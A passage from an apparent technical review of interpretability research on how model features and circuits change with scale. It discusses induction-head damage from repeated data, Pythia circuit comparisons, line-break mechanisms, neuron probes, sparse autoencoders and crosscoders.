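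The evidence about induction heads themselves is weaker. Prefix matching, the attention half of the circuit, worsened more than test loss when 3 to 20% of the tokens were repeats, but not consistently at higher shares. Effective size also exaggerates small changes in any score that barely improves with scale, because a slight drop can look like the loss of many parameters. The prefix-matching scores in *Reading Without a Reader* differed little between models, and the highest belonged to one with only 160 million parameters. The ratios in the table therefore don't show how much more one ability declined than another in absolute terms.

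The damage is easier to see in the predictions of attention-only models. A one-layer model trained without repeated data gave the correct ending after "Pot" a probability above 97% in the last three occurrences of "Potters", while one trained with 10% repeated data gave it less than 4%. In two-layer models, repeated data reduced the probability of "ley" in the invented word "unDursleyish" from 68% to 0.4%, although the model trained with repeated data did slightly better on a few other names.

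Repeated data also damaged copying in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, so the harm is not specific to induction heads. These models must copy by a cruder method, in which a head learns that if the current token is "Pot" and "ters" appeared earlier, "ters" is likely to come next. For one two-layer model, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a head of this cruder kind replaced the induction head. But when they traced each head's contribution to the predictions, they found no clear evidence of whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it.

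The harm comes from repeating documents across training. Repetition within a single context can have the opposite effect, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work that links repetition in training data to the emergence of induction heads. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can predict a repeated name in a new document only by copying it, but can recall the name without copying if it has memorized the document. Copying still helps on the unique 90% of the text, though, so this can't be the whole cause of the damage.

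### What the damage implies for ordinary scaling

Hernandez and colleagues connected a departure from the scaling law to a circuit that researchers understand, which few studies have done. However, they showed only a correlation. They varied the data and found that test loss, copying and prefix matching all got worse, but they did not repair the circuit to see how much the test loss would improve. Singh and colleagues' clamping method could test this by holding the matching step at its ideal behaviour while a small model trains on repeated text. The later studies by Muennighoff, Lovelace, Chudnovsky and their colleagues measured losses and in some cases task performance, but not circuits, so they don't confirm the 2022 findings about induction heads.

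The peak in test loss can occur without damage to any circuit. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced it in linear regression, with a learner that sees only some of the inputs that determine the answer. The hidden inputs act like noise, and repeating an example repeats the same noise, which distorts what the learner infers from that example. The distortion grows with the number of repeats and then levels off. If the total amount of repetition is fixed, repeating each example more often leaves fewer distinct examples to cause distortion, so the harm is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats.

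Even if losing induction heads raises the loss, it doesn't follow that models normally improve by gaining them. Healthy models with far fewer than 400 million parameters already have these heads, so a healthy model doesn't gain them in growing from 400 to 800 million. The 3% runs also weaken the inference, because a damaged model there had about the same test loss as a healthy model 1.15 times smaller but copied only as well as one up to three times smaller. Repetition therefore produced a model with a similar average loss to the 1.15 times smaller model but different abilities. The damaged model must have predicted some other text better to make up for its worse copying.

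## Comparing the features of small and large models directly

The models damaged by repeated data show that loss alone is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Other researchers have compared the representations, circuits and features of undamaged models of different sizes.

### Networks that differ only in width

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image classifiers and transformers at many widths. They set the starting weights and learning rates using maximal update parameterization, which keeps very wide networks from becoming lazy. In the main experiments, the networks trained on fresh or heavily varied data, so memorization had little effect.

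Networks above a certain width had about the same loss throughout training and gave the correct answer about the same score on individual test examples. That width was about 128 for a set of 5 million small images, 512 for ImageNet's larger photographs, and 4,000 for Wikipedia text.

Vyas and colleagues also found that the hidden layers were similar across widths. They compared the layers' kernels, which record how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs. A kernel has one entry per pair of inputs whatever the layer's width, so layers of different widths can be compared. However, two layers with the same kernel can have different neurons, and the comparison doesn't identify any features.

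The agreement also appears only where extra width has stopped lowering the loss, while scaling laws for width describe the range in which the networks still differ. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks matched the wide ones early in training and then fell behind, the narrowest first.

To test whether chance explains the narrow networks' disadvantage, Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of several narrow networks with different random starting weights. Averaging cancels errors that vary from network to network, but most of the gap between the narrow networks and a single wide one remained. Narrow networks must therefore share a defect. They might all lack the same rare features, but interference could also be responsible. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, the bias that suppresses false readings also lowers correct ones, more so in narrow networks, and averaging doesn't undo that.

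### Four circuits in the Pythia models

For particular tasks, researchers can check whether models of different sizes use the same circuit. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this with the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested four tasks:

- **Indirect objects:** after "Ann and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", the model should predict "Ann".
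- **Greater-than:** if a war began in 1732 and ended in "17", the next two digits should be above 32.
- **Verb agreement:** "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are" and not "is".
- **Pronouns:** a sentence about Paul should continue with "he".

They measured behaviour in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. To estimate how much each connection between components mattered, they used gradients to approximate the effect of replacing its activations with those from an altered prompt that had a different answer. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others carried activations from the altered prompt.

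The indirect-object circuit works in three steps. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect the name that occurs twice. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from that name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues worked out this circuit in the 160-million-parameter model and tested for the same steps in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they compared the effect of disabling the expected heads with the effect of disabling every head that could contribute. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. One small difference was that the 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads. Name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every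 size. Induction heads also form at similar times in small and large models.

The individual heads in a circuit can change even when the steps it carries out stay the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head stopped playing this role after about 30 billion tokens, and other heads took over. A head-by-head comparison of two models would therefore exaggerate how much their methods differ.

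Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. However, the Pythia family has only six sizes in this range. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than task, at 0.9, does. A larger circuit also doesn't imply more features. Circuit size is measured in attention heads and MLP layers, and a model with more of these can spread the same computation across more of them.

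The choice of tasks limits what these results show about scaling. Tigges and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that small models can do, and all but the smallest model ended training with about the same performance. They note that the similar timing across sizes fits the quantization model, in which networks trained on the same text first learn the skills needed most often to predict it. But larger models gain almost nothing on these tasks, so studying these circuits can't show what larger models gain elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks could show different trends. Few-shot learning may be one such task, because Yin and Steinhardt later found that larger models depend less on induction heads for it and more on function-vector heads.

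### Line breaks in a small and a very large model

Models of very different sizes have learned to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta, or discrete skills, in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. They grouped next-token predictions by their gradients, because predictions that depend on the same skill should push the weights in similar directions. One of the 400 groups consisted of these line breaks.

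*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traced how a far larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, performs this skill. To predict a line break, the model has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit. It has to infer this from only a list of tokens, which vary in length.

The mechanism has four stages:

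1. In the early layers, many attention heads together accumulate the lengths of the tokens into a character count. As the count rises from 1 to 150, the average activation moves along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of its variation.
2. A similar curve represents the line width.
3. Further attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the two line up when the number of characters left falls within a certain range. Several heads cover different ranges, and together they give a fairly precise estimate.
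4. The model represents the characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Interventions supported this account. Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count with a different one changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line.

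Gurnee and colleagues remark that even tiny models can break lines correctly, given enough context, but grouping predictions by their gradients doesn't show how the smaller model does this. It could have the same curve with more noise, or use a cruder rule. Researchers could compare small and large models by reading the character count out of every Pythia model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a set of linear readouts is typically off by about five characters. If the smaller models had the same curve and only the error shrank with size, the larger models would have a better version of the same feature.

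### Features that gain a neuron, split or stay the same

Wes Gurnee had earlier led a broader comparison, which did find changes with size. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, including the language of a passage, parts of speech, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

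For each feature, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect it from the activations of at most k neurons, lowering k from 256 to 1. They rated each probe by its F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most instances of the feature and raises few false alarms. If a probe does well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature.

On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but the features followed several patterns:

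| Change with size | Examples | Explanation suggested by Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A single neuron comes to track the feature | Facts about people, some programming languages | The feature is too far down the list of useful features for small models |
| One neuron's feature splits into narrower ones | Text in capitals, which may be an abbreviation, a constant in code or shouting | Larger models can afford separate neurons for each case |
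| Little change | Parts of speech, compound words | Even small models learn the feature |

The measurements do not fully support these explanations. A small model with no neuron for a feature may still represent it as a direction across many neurons. When a larger model has a dedicated neuron, the feature may be new or just easier to separate from others, which is consistent with both "more features" and "better features". Probing more neurons helps, since a feature that a probe can detect using 256 neurons is not missing. But the probe may be combining several narrower features into a broad one. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, found separate neurons that responded to different sports, which made a single "athlete" neuron unnecessary.

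They also removed neurons that responded to French text. Removing one raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 44 times as many neurons, which would follow if the larger model used proportionally more neurons for French. The extra neurons might duplicate one another or respond to narrower things, such as French legal terms, and removing one neuron at a time doesn't show which.

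### What a sparse autoencoder measures

Probes can find only the features that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version used by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it turns an activation vector x into feature strengths z and back again:

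z = TopK(W_enc (x - b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b is a learned offset. Training minimizes the squared difference between x̂ and x.

The size of the dictionary affects which features it contains. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic, trained dictionaries of different sizes on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. Chemical elements that came up often in text were more likely to have a feature of their own, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer elements. Because the model was the same throughout, the information about rare elements was already in it, and the result doesn't show how features differ between small and large language models.

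*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the pattern. Under its assumptions, a dictionary too small for all the true features recovers approximately the most common ones, and a larger dictionary also recovers rarer ones. The quantization model predicts that language models add features in the same order as they grow. Researchers who enlarge the dictionary along with the model could therefore find rarer features in larger models even if all the models had the same features.

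Larger dictionaries can also split features, replacing a broad feature with several narrower ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested this on small networks trained on three parity tasks, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. Training penalized the autoencoders for strong or numerous active features. With a sufficient penalty, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak one it kept rising because the dictionary divided single features into spurious parts.

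Curved features make counting even harder. Claude represents the number of characters in the current line, a single quantity, along a curve in six dimensions. A dictionary of 10 million features uses ten of them to cover this curve, each active over a range of counts. One could reasonably count this representation as one feature, six or ten. Gurnee and colleagues found these features in dictionaries of several sizes, but some split further by line width.

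Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting weights. In Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features it uses. A feature found in a large model but not in a small one could therefore be missing from the small model's dictionary by chance.

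### Holding the dictionary fixed while the model grows

A fairer comparison uses the same kind of dictionary on every model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* argues that feature counts obtained with identical settings can be compared even though their absolute values mean little. Its parity test only partly supports this, because it varied the dictionary but not the size of the network.

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of increasing size with the same design as GPT-4, always keeping 32 features active per token. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. We'd expect this if larger models represent more features.

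We'd also expect this if larger models use more features *at once*. A fixed limit of 32 would then omit more of each activation in a larger model, even if the total number of features were the same. Curved features or unstructured noise in the larger activations could have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues suggest such noise as one reason their error curves level off above zero.

Adjusting the limit on active features to the size of the model doesn't solve the problem. *ScopeSAE* (2026) set the limit in proportion to the model's width, and the number of features it found grew with model size across four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Part of that increase may come from the higher limit. The comparison also mixes two model families, Llama and Qwen, which differ in more than size.

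*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) held more settings constant, using 16,384 features and an average of 20 active per token to compare ten models, including seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Each feature had a learned coefficient that determined how long it stayed active across the text. The median coefficient generally rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across all ten models and 0.89 within the Pythia family (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

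Since the number of features was fixed, this result is about what kind of features the models have. A feature that lasts for many tokens is more likely to represent a topic or situation than a single word, so the trend is consistent with larger models building more abstract features. The paper suggests that larger models have more capacity to track long contexts, but does not test this. The trend could also come from the size of the dictionary. If larger models have more features in total, a dictionary of 16,384 covers a smaller and more selective part of them, and it might favour long-lasting features because they are active on more tokens. The trend could then appear even if the small models have the same long-lasting features. Repeating the comparison with several dictionary sizes would show how much the size affects the result.

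### Matching features between models

Researchers can also try to pair up the features of two models instead of counting them. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which is about four times larger, to pair features that were active on the same text. They then tested whether the paired features had similar relationships to one another in the two models. The similarity was strongest in the middle layers and much weaker in the early and late ones.

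The pairing selects features that behave alike, so the result shows what the two models have in common. It gives little evidence of how many of the larger model's features have no counterpart in the smaller one.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) converted one model's activations into those of another from the same family using a linear map plus a constant shift. Autoencoders transferred with this map finished training faster than those trained from scratch. In some cases, steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, also worked in the other model without further training. Much of what a small model represents must therefore have a counterpart in the large one that a linear map can find. The larger model could still have many other features, because the map doesn't need to account for everything in it.

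Another approach trains a single dictionary on several models at once. *SharedSAE* (2026) shows that this is possible for the language models it tested. A related tool, the crosscoder, gives each feature a vector in each model. If a feature's vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature belongs only to the first.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) warns that standard crosscoders are biased towards shared features. One remedy it tests reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared features, which have the same direction in both models and are allowed to be active more often than the others. These features absorb most of what the models have in common, leaving the rest of the dictionary free to represent differences. Without such a correction, a crosscoder trained on a small and a large model would tend to make them look too similar.

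Paulo and Belrose's result suggests another check before concluding that two models have different features. Researchers could train two dictionaries on the larger model alone and measure how well they match. If the small model's dictionary matches the larger model's just as well, the unmatched features are not evidence that the models differ. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their OLMo models by inventing tasks, so they knew in advance which features to look for.

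### Three pictures of what scaling changes

The difficulty of interpreting a large model depends on how its features differ from those of a small one. Suppose a trained network is a compressed form of a much larger, sparse network, which has a separate unit for every feature and uses only a few units on any input. Eric Michaud, who led the work on the quantization model, has described three possible effects of scaling on this sparse network.

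One possibility is that a larger model keeps the smaller model's features and adds rarer ones. Interpretations of the small model would then remain useful, and the extra work would be in interpreting the added features. In the quantization model with alpha = 0.4, when a network grows from 1,000 quanta, or skills, to 10,000, the 9,000 added skills help on only about 3% of predictions. Explaining a typical prediction would take little more work than before, but checking the whole model for a rare, dangerous skill could take ten times as much.

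Another possibility is that scaling replaces all the features, in which case research on small models would be of little use for understanding large ones. The stitching results and the Pythia circuits are evidence against this, at least for models of one family and for tasks that small models can do. Abstract features might still gradually replace narrower ones, which would fit Grosse and colleagues' evidence that larger models generalize more abstractly.

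In Michaud's remaining picture, larger models gain features that are useful on many inputs but too hard for small models to learn, as in Minniti and colleagues' x^8 example. There might be few such features, so the dictionary would not have to grow much. But each would contribute to many predictions, so even a typical prediction by the large model would need a new explanation. Interpretations of small models would then be misleading about the large model's ordinary behaviour, as well as incomplete about its rare skills.

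A crosscoder corrected for its bias towards shared features could help distinguish these explanations. If scaling mainly adds rare features, those found only in the larger model should seldom be active. If it adds common but difficult features, some of those found only in the larger model should be active on a large share of ordinary text. If the larger model replaces the smaller model's features wholesale, the two would share few features, whether rare or common.
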